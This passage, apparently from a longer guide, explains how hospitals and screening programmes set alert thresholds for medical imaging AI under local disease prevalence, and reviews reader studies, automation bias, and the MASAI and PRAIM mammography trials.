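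The argument from delay depends on whether patients would otherwise wait or go without a report. A clinic with no one to read its head scans overnight might be right to use a tool that misses 10% of bleeds. The Stockholm hospital, where a second radiologist reads every scan and misses fewer than 5% of bleeds, would harm patients if it replaced that radiologist with the same tool. A vendor that cites a shortage should therefore show how long patients at the hospital in question wait for a report, and how many come to harm while waiting.

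## Choosing the alert threshold for the local population

Each alert threshold corresponds to one point on the ROC curve, so a hospital that lowers its threshold to meet a limit on missed findings also accepts more false alarms. The best threshold for one hospital can be a poor choice for another where the disease is rarer.

### Why balanced test data give the wrong threshold

The table shows the hypothetical brain-bleed tool at four thresholds. The "low" threshold gives the 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity used so far.

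| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors per 1,000 scans, half with a bleed | Errors per 1,000 scans, 1% with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 73% | 5 misses, 135 false alarms | 0.1 misses, 267 false alarms |
| Low | 95% | 90% | 25 misses, 50 false alarms | 0.5 misses, 99 false alarms |
| High | 85% | 97% | 75 misses, 15 false alarms | 1.5 misses, 30 false alarms |
| Very high | 70% | 99% | 150 misses, 5 false alarms | 3 misses, 10 false alarms |

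A developer who tunes the tool for the fewest errors on data where half the scans are positive will choose the low threshold. At a hospital with a prevalence of 1%, that threshold produces 99 false alarms per 1,000 scans. The high threshold would produce about 70 fewer but miss one more bleed.

Repeating the developer's method on local data doesn't help. At 1% prevalence, the very high threshold produces the fewest errors of the four, about 13, but software that flags nothing produces only 10. Counting errors gives a missed bleed the same weight as a false alarm, so when bleeds are rare, the method favours thresholds that flag almost nothing. The hospital needs to know its own prevalence and decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

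### Correcting a score for the local prevalence

Some tools give each scan a score that is meant to be a probability. The score is calibrated if it matches what actually happens, so that half of the scans scored 50% show a bleed. A tool calibrated at a prevalence of 30% will overstate the probability at a hospital where bleeds are rarer. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of a bleed divided by the probability of no bleed:

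corrected odds = original odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

A score of 50% means odds of 1. A prevalence of 30% means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429, and a prevalence of 1% means odds of 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. The corrected odds are therefore 1 × 0.0101 / 0.429, or 0.0236. Dividing by 1.0236 gives a probability of about 2%.

| Score at 30% prevalence | Corrected for 10% prevalence | Corrected for 1% prevalence |
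|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 2% |
| 90% | 70% | 18% |
| 99% | 96% | 70% |

The correction keeps the scans in the same order, so the ROC curve stays the same, but a fixed threshold will flag different scans. If the hospital with 1% prevalence corrected its scores but kept flagging scans above 50%, it would flag only those that originally scored about 98% or more, and would miss many bleeds. Corrected probabilities are useful only with a threshold that reflects the harm of missed bleeds and of false alarms.

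### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Lowering the threshold a little catches some more bleeds and raises some more false alarms. It is worth doing as long as the harm avoided is greater than the harm added. The two are equal where the slope of the ROC curve is:

slope = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The slope is the sensitivity gained for each extra point of false-positive rate. Moving the brain-bleed tool from the very high threshold to the high one raises sensitivity by 15 points and the false-positive rate by 2 points, a slope of 7.5. The next step down, to the low threshold, has a slope of 10 / 7, or 1.4, and the last step has a slope of 4 / 17, or 0.24.

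Suppose a hospital considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 10%, the formula gives 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The hospital should lower its threshold from high to low, because the slope for that step is 1.4, which is above 0.45. It should not go on to the very low threshold, because the slope for that step is 0.24. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives 4.95, so the hospital should stop at the high threshold. At 30%, it gives 0.12, so the hospital should use the very low threshold.

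Adding up the costs directly gives the same answers. The table counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Threshold | Cost per 1,000 scans at 1% prevalence | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 269 | 263 | 249 |
| Low | 109 | 190 | 370 |
| High | 60 | 327 | 921 |
| Very high | 70 | 609 | 1,807 |

This method can conflict with a limit on misses. At 1% prevalence it selects a threshold that misses 15% of bleeds, which a hospital with a 5% limit couldn't use. That hospital would have to choose the low threshold, which does less harm overall only if a miss is at least 69 times as bad as a false alarm. If its doctors don't believe a miss is that much worse, they should reconsider either the limit or the figure of 20.

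The cost rule also has a version for calibrated probabilities. The hospital should flag a scan when the probability of a bleed is above:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With a ratio of 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and it applies at any prevalence as long as the scores have been corrected for it. A hospital that can't correct the scores can move the threshold instead. For the tool calibrated at 30% prevalence, a corrected probability of 4.8% at 1% prevalence corresponds to an original score of 68%. Correcting the scores and also moving the threshold would count the low prevalence twice and miss bleeds that the hospital wanted to catch.

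### Comparing thresholds when the costs are disputed

Few hospitals can agree on a single cost ratio. An emergency doctor who has seen a patient die of a missed bleed may choose 50, while a radiologist who has to deal with the false alarms may choose 5. Net benefit shows whether the disagreement matters:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / all scans

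Net benefit is the number of bleeds caught, minus a deduction for false alarms. Software that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 scans at a prevalence of 10%.

| Threshold | A miss is 5 times as bad | 20 times as bad | 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50 | 87 | 94 |
| Low | 77 | 91 | 93 |
| High | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Very high | 68 | 70 | 70 |
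| Flag every scan | −80 | 55 | 82 |

The doctor and the radiologist prefer different settings, but the low threshold is within three bleeds per 1,000 scans of the best in every column. It is the best of the four for ratios between about 6 and 38, so people whose estimates fall in that range don't need to agree on an exact ratio. At a prevalence of 1%, the high threshold is best for ratios between about 13 and 69.

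The last row matters most in screening, where it means sending everyone for the follow-up test. If a tool can't outperform that option at a ratio its users find reasonable, the programme would do better without the tool. The row has little meaning in triage, because flagging every scan gives none of them priority.

### When more than the prevalence has changed

The score correction assumes that only the prevalence differs between the two hospitals. The mix of patients often differs too, and the corrected scores can then be too high or too low.

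At the hospital with 30% prevalence, a score of 50% was 2.3 times as common among scans with a bleed as among scans without one. Correcting that score to 2% for the new hospital assumes the ratio is the same there. If the new hospital sees smaller bleeds, which more often get middling scores, and the ratio is really 7, the true probability is 6.6%. This is above the 4.8% threshold, so the scan should be flagged, but the corrected score of 2% leaves it unflagged. If instead a different scanner produces streaks that give healthy scans this score twice as often, the true probability is about 1%, and the tool will raise more false alarms than the hospital planned for.

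The correction also fails if the scores weren't calibrated to begin with. Many products give a number from 0 to 100 that is not a probability, and some, like the Danish hospital's RAPID ICH, show doctors only the flag. A hospital using one of these products can't use the odds formula, but it can still choose a threshold from sensitivity and specificity measured on its own patients if the vendor will change the setting.

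### Thirty imaging tasks under changed prevalence

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues measured how much damage an uncorrected change in prevalence does. Their 30 tasks included X-rays and MRI scans, but also microscope slides, retinal photographs and endoscopy. They trained a neural network for each task and tested it first on balanced data. They then removed images from a separate test set to make the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest.

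Three things went wrong as the imbalance grew:

- The networks' scores drifted further from the true probabilities.
- Thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best ones.
- Common summary measures from the balanced test stopped predicting results at the new prevalence. Accuracy was off by as much as 18 percentage points, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, by as much as 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

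Their remedy starts with an estimate of the prevalence at the new hospital, for example from medical records, and needs no labelled images from there. The developer recalibrates the scores on existing labelled images, weighting each image by how much more or less common its class will be at the new hospital. For a move from 30% to 1% prevalence, a scan with a bleed gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.30 and a scan without one gets 0.99 / 0.70. The first weight divided by the second is 0.0236, the same factor as in the odds correction. The developer then uses the new prevalence and how serious each type of error is to set the threshold and predict performance. Finally, the developer tests the tool on real local data.

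Recalibration kept the scores close to the true probabilities even at the greatest class imbalance tested, and lowered the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with the unadjusted networks. It still worked when the prevalences supplied were slightly wrong. Temperature scaling, a popular simpler method, was not enough because it makes scores more or less extreme but can't shift them all towards the rarer or more common class.

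These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers changed prevalence by removing images, so the assumption behind the correction held automatically. In tasks with two classes, the rarer class never fell below about 9%, whereas many screening programmes have a prevalence below 1%. The 25% saving also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Few developers take the first step, recalibration. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found one that explicitly mentioned it.

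### The RARE25 challenge

Choosing the right threshold can't make up for a weak ROC curve, and when disease is rare the curve has to be extremely good. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition, RARE25, that tested this in endoscopy rather than radiology. The software looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in camera images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux has altered the lining of the lower gullet.

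Eleven teams from seven countries trained their software on 3,095 images, 158 of them abnormal. The organisers tested it on more than 26,000 hidden images, 12% of them abnormal. To imitate routine check-ups, they drew 1,000 samples with 100 normal images for every abnormal one, and ranked the teams by PPV at 90% sensitivity.

The winning team's software had a PPV of 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each true one. On the full test set, where prevalence was higher, its PPV was 32%. Its AUC was 0.92, which many researchers would call excellent, but a PPV of 3.5% at this sensitivity means that it flagged about a quarter of the normal images. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have had to flag fewer than 1% of the normal images.

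The winners came from the German Cancer Research Center, where Godau works, and recalibrated their scores for the expected prevalence. Recalibration can't explain their win, because it doesn't change the order of the images and so doesn't change the PPV at a given sensitivity. It would matter to a hospital that had to fix a threshold in advance. The competition instead used the test images to find each team's threshold for 90% sensitivity, so even 3.5% may be optimistic for real use.

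Another team had a warning during development, when its model's AUC fell from an average of 0.95 on held-out training images to 0.77 on the organisers' validation images. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so rarer disease can't explain the drop, and correcting for prevalence wouldn't have fixed it. The training images came from two hospitals and the validation images from twelve, and Jaspers and colleagues attributed the drop to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions.

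### Tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray

Tuberculosis programmes have more practical experience of setting thresholds than most hospitals do. Software scores each chest X-ray, and people whose score is above the threshold give a sputum sample for a rapid molecular test. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test, while a miss leaves someone with an infectious disease untreated. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products met WHO's standards for screening people aged 15 and over.

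WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets accuracy targets for new screening tests of any kind, including software. The targets depend on prevalence and the test's role.

| Role of the test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity, for prevalence down to 1% | Optimal sensitivity / specificity, for prevalence down to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| The only screening test | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
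| One of two screening tests in sequence | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| A cheap, simple test for places that current tools don't reach | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

WHO worked backwards from two aims. Screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of people with tuberculosis (50% for the minimum version of the cheap test), and about 5% of those sent for diagnosis should have the disease. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no test in its model met both aims.

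A single tool could meet the first minimum target at one threshold and the third at another. The table shows the expected results at each threshold among 10,000 people, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. An "unneeded test" is a sputum test on someone without tuberculosis.

| Prevalence | 90% / 80%: missed cases | 90% / 80%: unneeded tests | 60% / 98%: missed cases | 60% / 98%: unneeded tests | Extra unneeded tests per extra case found |
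|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 1,700 | 600 | 170 | 3 |
| 5% | 50 | 1,900 | 200 | 190 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,980 | 40 | 198 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 1,990 | 20 | 199 | 119 |

The top row is typical of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* puts prevalence in this group at 10–20%, and the more sensitive setting is an easy choice for them. The bottom row shows the lowest prevalence at which WHO recommends screening whole communities. At that prevalence, the more sensitive setting leads to 119 unneeded tests for each extra case found.

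Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, found the same pattern for two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't causing illness. Switching to the more sensitive but less specific test would produce 37.7 extra false positives for each extra case detected in the United States, where prevalence was about 5%, but 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where it was about 55%. They argue that countries should set thresholds locally instead of accepting the manufacturer's single global value.

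Real software performs worse than the table implies. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults in seven countries who had been coughing for at least two weeks. With each product's threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Three products reached 70%, the older target for testing people with symptoms, but none reached 80%. Healthier people in a community may have fewer other lung problems that cause false alarms, but any tuberculosis they have may be at an earlier stage and harder to see.

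Accuracy also differed between countries and groups of patients. Separate thresholds helped in most cases, but they didn't solve the problem for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had had tuberculosis before. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so it can't help much where the software is poor at telling ill people from healthy people.

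### How a programme in Manila set its threshold

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières chose a threshold in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Its mobile X-ray truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could test 30 of those the software flagged. The charity therefore needed a threshold at which the software would flag no more than about 35% of people.

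Before using the software, the team ran it on 641 X-rays that radiologists had already read. The radiologists had sent 35% of those people for a sputum test, and a threshold of 27 would have flagged the same share. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to catch more cases. In the first two weeks the software flagged 37.5%, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28.

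Eight months later, the team checked how many people scoring just above the threshold had tuberculosis. Of 473 samples from people scoring 28 to 31, only seven were positive, and the team raised the threshold to 32. The table compares 32 with higher thresholds, including the manufacturer's recommendation of 60.

| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
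| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The team's choice of threshold shows roughly how it valued a missed case. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 avoided 56 unneeded tests for each additional missed case. Raising it further to 40 would have avoided only about 29 for each additional missed case. By stopping at 32, the team in effect treated a missed case as worse than 29 unneeded tests but not as bad as 56. The manufacturer's setting would have missed a quarter of the cases.

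The true number of missed cases is higher at every threshold, because the 340 cases don't include anyone who scored below 28. Those people usually gave a sample only if they had symptoms. Matching the radiologists' referral rate was a quick way to start, but it didn't test accuracy, because the software and the radiologists could each flag 35% of people but not the same ones.

A more rigorous method is to test everyone, whatever their score, and then choose the threshold. Stop TB Partnership's training course *Introduction to Threshold Selection* gives 138 as the number of confirmed cases needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that means screening 27,600 people. Programmes that can't afford this can begin with a published threshold, or with one matched to their radiologists' referral rate as in Manila, and adjust it as results come in.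 The course says that only the manufacturer can change the setting in the software, so buyers should confirm before purchase that the manufacturer will change it on request.

A threshold chosen for one version of a product may not suit the next. The course gives preliminary figures for two versions of CAD4TB, the software used in Manila. At a threshold of 50, version 6 had a sensitivity of 97% and avoided 30% of sputum tests, while version 7 had a sensitivity of 90% and avoided 52%. A programme that installed the update and kept its threshold would have missed about three times as many cases, even though version 7 is, according to the course, the better product.

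### How alarm fatigue changes the cost of a false alarm

The cost formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but the hundredth in a week may do more harm than the first. In Manila, too many samples would have delayed the laboratory's results, and because people in the district often move for work, some patients with tuberculosis would have left before hearing that they had it. The programme bought two more testing machines and hired technicians, which reduced the harm from each false alarm and made a lower threshold easier to justify.

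In a hospital, the limit is more often the doctors' attention. At a prevalence of 1%, moving the brain-bleed tool from the low threshold to the high one avoids 69 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Using the figure of 74 seconds each from the study mentioned earlier, that saves less than an hour and a half of reading time, which hardly seems worth an extra missed bleed. But if false alarms lead doctors to ignore the tool, its correct flags also become less useful.

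Suppose doctors respond promptly to 80% of flags at the low threshold, where 9% are correct, and to 95% at the high threshold, where 22% are correct. Per 1,000 scans, the tool flags 9.5 bleeds at the low threshold, and doctors respond promptly to 7.6 of them. At the high threshold, it flags 8.5 and they respond promptly to 8.1. More patients with bleeds therefore get prompt attention at the high threshold, although the tool is less sensitive there. The low threshold gets prompt attention to more of these patients only if doctors' response rate there is at least 89% of their rate at the high one.

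Those response rates are invented, and good measurements would be more useful than any refinement of the formula. Jaspers and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can wear down doctors' trust and prolong procedures, but their competition tested only software, so it couldn't measure how large the effect is. The interviews in Manila suggest that misses damage trust too. Staff there lost confidence when the software passed an X-ray that looked abnormal to them, and regained it as they saw results from their own patients. Raising the threshold to prevent alarm fatigue could therefore reduce trust if it leads to more misses that doctors notice.

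False alarms also add up across findings. If a tool checks for 12 conditions with a specificity of 97% for each, and its false alarms are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 31% of scans that show none of the conditions. A hospital that sets each threshold separately could find every one reasonable and still have more alarms than its doctors will take seriously. It should total the expected false alarms from all its tools, and raise thresholds first for the findings where a delay does the least harm.

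## Testing the tool together with radiologists

How radiologists respond to a tool can matter as much as where the hospital sets its threshold. With most tools a radiologist still reads every scan, so what protects patients is the sensitivity of the two together. The radiologist may dismiss a correct flag, accept a wrong one, or look less carefully at a scan that the tool left unflagged. For missed findings, the arithmetic is:

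sensitivity of the pair = (tool's sensitivity × share of correct flags the radiologist accepts) + (tool's miss rate × share of unflagged cases the radiologist finds)

Suppose a radiologist who catches 90% of brain bleeds unaided starts using a tool. The table gives the sensitivity of the radiologist and tool together, for a strong tool and a weak one.

| How the radiologist responds | Tool with 95% sensitivity | Tool with 70% sensitivity |
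|---|---|---|
| Accepts 99% of correct flags and finds 70% of unflagged bleeds | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Accepts 99% of correct flags but finds only 30% of unflagged bleeds | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| Accepts only 90% of correct flags and finds 70% of unflagged bleeds | 89.0% | 84.0% |

In three of the six cases, the radiologist would do better without the tool. Reading a scan less carefully after the tool gives an all-clear does little harm if the tool rarely misses anything, but a lot if it often does.

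Radiologists using a tool can also be far more accurate than the tool alone. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the software missed 45 of about 1,100 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while radiologists using it missed 12 bleeds and raised four false alarms. Because all the radiologists had the software's results, the comparison doesn't show how many bleeds they would have missed without it.

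### How a reader study works

A reader study measures that difference. Several clinicians read the same old scans with and without the tool, and researchers compare both sets of answers with the reference standard. In a fully crossed study, every clinician reads every scan both ways, so ten readers and 200 scans produce 4,000 readings. This design needs fewer scans than any other because each reader is compared with themselves. The readings are not independent, though. If 100 of the scans show cancer, the study still has only 100 cancers and ten readers, so its confidence intervals have to account for chance in the selection of both.

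The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software describes two ways of ordering the readings. One is a cross-over design, in which readers see half the scans with the tool and half without, then take a break and read them all again with the halves swapped. The break, called a washout period, should last at least four weeks so that readers forget the images. Because each session includes readings with and without the tool, any difference between the sessions, such as tiredness, affects both conditions equally.

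In a sequential design, the reader first decides alone, then sees the tool's output and may revise the decision. This suits tools that radiologists consult after their own reading, and it needs no washout period. However, the second look gives readers extra time, which might improve their answers even without a tool. Readers who know that help is coming may also report too little the first time, which makes the tool seem more useful than it is. To discourage this, researchers can end a random share of cases after the unaided reading and tell the reader only after they have answered.

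The FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve, such as the area under it (AUC), as the main endpoint, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. It wants those two to be based on an explicit decision, such as whether to call a woman back for more tests. Radiologists' AUC can rise just because they become more confident about cancers they would have reported anyway, so a hospital interested in missed cancers should look first at the results based on decisions.

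Published studies are often small. Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 of them in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*. The typical study had five or six readers and about 160 patients, and on average half the patients had cancer. Four studies had no washout period between readings, four didn't report how they dealt with readers' memory of the cases, and most of the rest waited between a week and six months. Pooled sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. Those are large gains, but the reviewers had concerns about bias in half of the studies.

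Even a well-run reader study differs from ordinary clinical work. Readers know that no patient depends on their answer, and phone calls don't interrupt them. They also see far more disease than usual, which alone changes how people read scans. And they use the tool for only a few sessions, whereas a radiologist who has used it for a year may trust it more because it has been right, or may have learned where it fails. A reader study is therefore better evidence that a tool helps than of how much it will help in practice.

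### When the advice is wrong

Some reader studies include wrong advice on purpose to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with advice they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong.

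A newer experiment found a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The readers followed the wrong rating in 36% of those cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34% when they saw it after their own reading. The first figure probably overstates the AI's influence, since some readers would have been off by one category without it.

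Both rates fell to about 17–18% when readers saw heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI. But they saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds, so some of the improvement may come from having already read the same mammograms twice.

Neither experiment tested the most common danger in screening, a cancer that the software doesn't mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action*, using a real product from Lunit and ten readers from the British screening programme. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also paused on these images slightly less often with the AI.

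With the AI, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. The software showed a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman before they saw the marks, and only two did afterwards.

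The readers may also have recalled fewer women in the second round because they had become more reluctant to recall anyone, and this possibility weakens the headline result. Every reader did the unaided round first and the AI round six weeks later, so this was not a cross-over study. Recalls fell in both groups, by 32 percentage points among the missed cancers and 18 points among the false alarms. If the readers had become more reluctant in general, part of the 32-point drop was unrelated to the AI's failure to flag those cancers. I think some of the effect is real, because the eye-tracking results support it, but its size is uncertain.

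Even at full size, the effect applies only to cancers the tool misses. If a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, a 32-point drop in detection of those ten means radiologists would miss about three more. The tool is still worth having if it helps them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. In the eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the cancer is in a suspicious area, but it could lead them to miss a cancer elsewhere.

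False AI findings mostly mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine readers on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of them with a false AI finding of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst). The three least experienced readers found every real aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it. But they also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with nine without the AI. The table compares the effect of experience in three of these experiments.

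| Experiment | What it measured | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and with wrong advice | 80%, then 20% | 82%, then 46% |
| Pesapane's study, in AuntMinnieEurope | Wrong advice followed when it came first | 42% | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | False findings rated as certainly not an aneurysm, without and with AI | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |

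Experience therefore gives radiologists only partial protection against AI errors, and it may help least when the AI wrongly reports a scan as clear. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The experts in Kim's study did well, but the study included no aneurysms that the AI had missed, so their result doesn't show how often they would catch one. Many of the study's readers trusted that a commercial product would be highly sensitive and worried little about what it might miss. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

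An improvement in average accuracy can hide harm to beginners' performance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points after they saw the AI's feedback, but their accuracy on X-rays that showed disease fell by 3.4 points.

Radiologists can also be too sceptical of software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or software. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from software. But they also dismissed 13 of 316 first readings that had correctly found a cancer, and all 13 came from the software. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the software read first and 90.7% when a person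 did.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on a tool and radiologists working together comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

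The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, or 12% fewer. The trial was designed to test whether AI was non-inferior, meaning that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the 1.20 allowed, so AI narrowly met this criterion.

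For every 100,000 women, standard reading would leave about 176 interval cancers. The confidence interval for the difference with AI runs from 62 fewer to 32 more. The trial therefore rules out a large increase, but doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The interval cancers in the AI group were somewhat less worrying, with 38 larger tumours compared with 48 in the standard-reading group, although this comparison is only descriptive.

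Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. With the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the published rates correspond to these counts:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
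| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| All cancers counted | about 420 | about 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard reading, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, although two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had nearly the same number. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Others of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that standard reading would have found at the next round, or that would never have made the woman ill.

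The true gain in sensitivity depends on the answer. If all 65 cancers were harmless, AI-supported screening found 273 of 355 important cancers, or 77%, which is 3 points more than standard reading. If the control group had 65 equally important cancers still undetected, standard reading found 262 of 420, or 62%, and the gain was 18 points. The published gain of about 7 points lies between these extremes.

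Interval cancers are a better test of sensitivity than the detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. The detection rate leaves out missed cancers, depends on prevalence, and counts a harmless tumour the same as a deadly one. Interval cancers are mostly ones that caused symptoms after a clear result, so they are closer to the misses that harm patients. They are still an imperfect count, because some grew after the mammogram, and a missed cancer that causes no symptoms before the next screening round isn't included.

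Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed British women for 39 months and found a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for Google's software alone. These figures are not comparable with MASAI's 80.5%, which comes from a shorter follow-up and a full screening process.

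MASAI tested that process as a whole. Radiologists read 44% less, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The trial didn't measure the effect of the AI's marks separately from that of using fewer second readers, so a hospital that bought the same software but organised the reading differently couldn't assume the same result.

### PRAIM and the problem of choice

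The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. A woman counted in the AI group if either radiologist used it.

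The software helped by tagging more than half of the examinations as normal in the worklist and by raising a "safety net" alert if a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear. The alert came only after the radiologist's own reading, so it couldn't influence the first impression.

But radiologists could see the normal tags before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged normal with the AI and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom. This left more cancers in the control group than random assignment would have. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues then compared women with the same AI result and the same radiologists, and published adjusted rates of 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

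The adjustment is sensible, but much of the result depends on it. Recalls were higher with AI before the adjustment (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4 without AI) and slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3). To check for bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a fake intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain.

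More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. Their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. The 2025 paper has no data on interval cancers, so it can't show whether finding more cancers led to fewer missed ones.

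In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts from the software during daily work and rejected 1,156 of them, just over half. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only longer follow-up will show how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

Radiologists in the study's AI group may also have read examinations less carefully when the software tagged them as normal. Among examinations with that tag, radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers in 107,164 women, and those in the AI group found 20 in 154,891. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The numbers are small, and the way radiologists chose their examinations could explain the gap. If the tags caused it, they led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted the software's alerts.

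### Who waits longer when a tool sorts the queue

A triage tool is meant to change when a radiologist reads a scan, so its benefit and harm are both measured in minutes. If the tool misses a bleed, that scan can wait longer than it would have without the tool, because flagged scans are read first.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers, worked out how much longer with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Their simplest model has one radiologist, who breaks off from an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives. The share of scans that the tool flags is:

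share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

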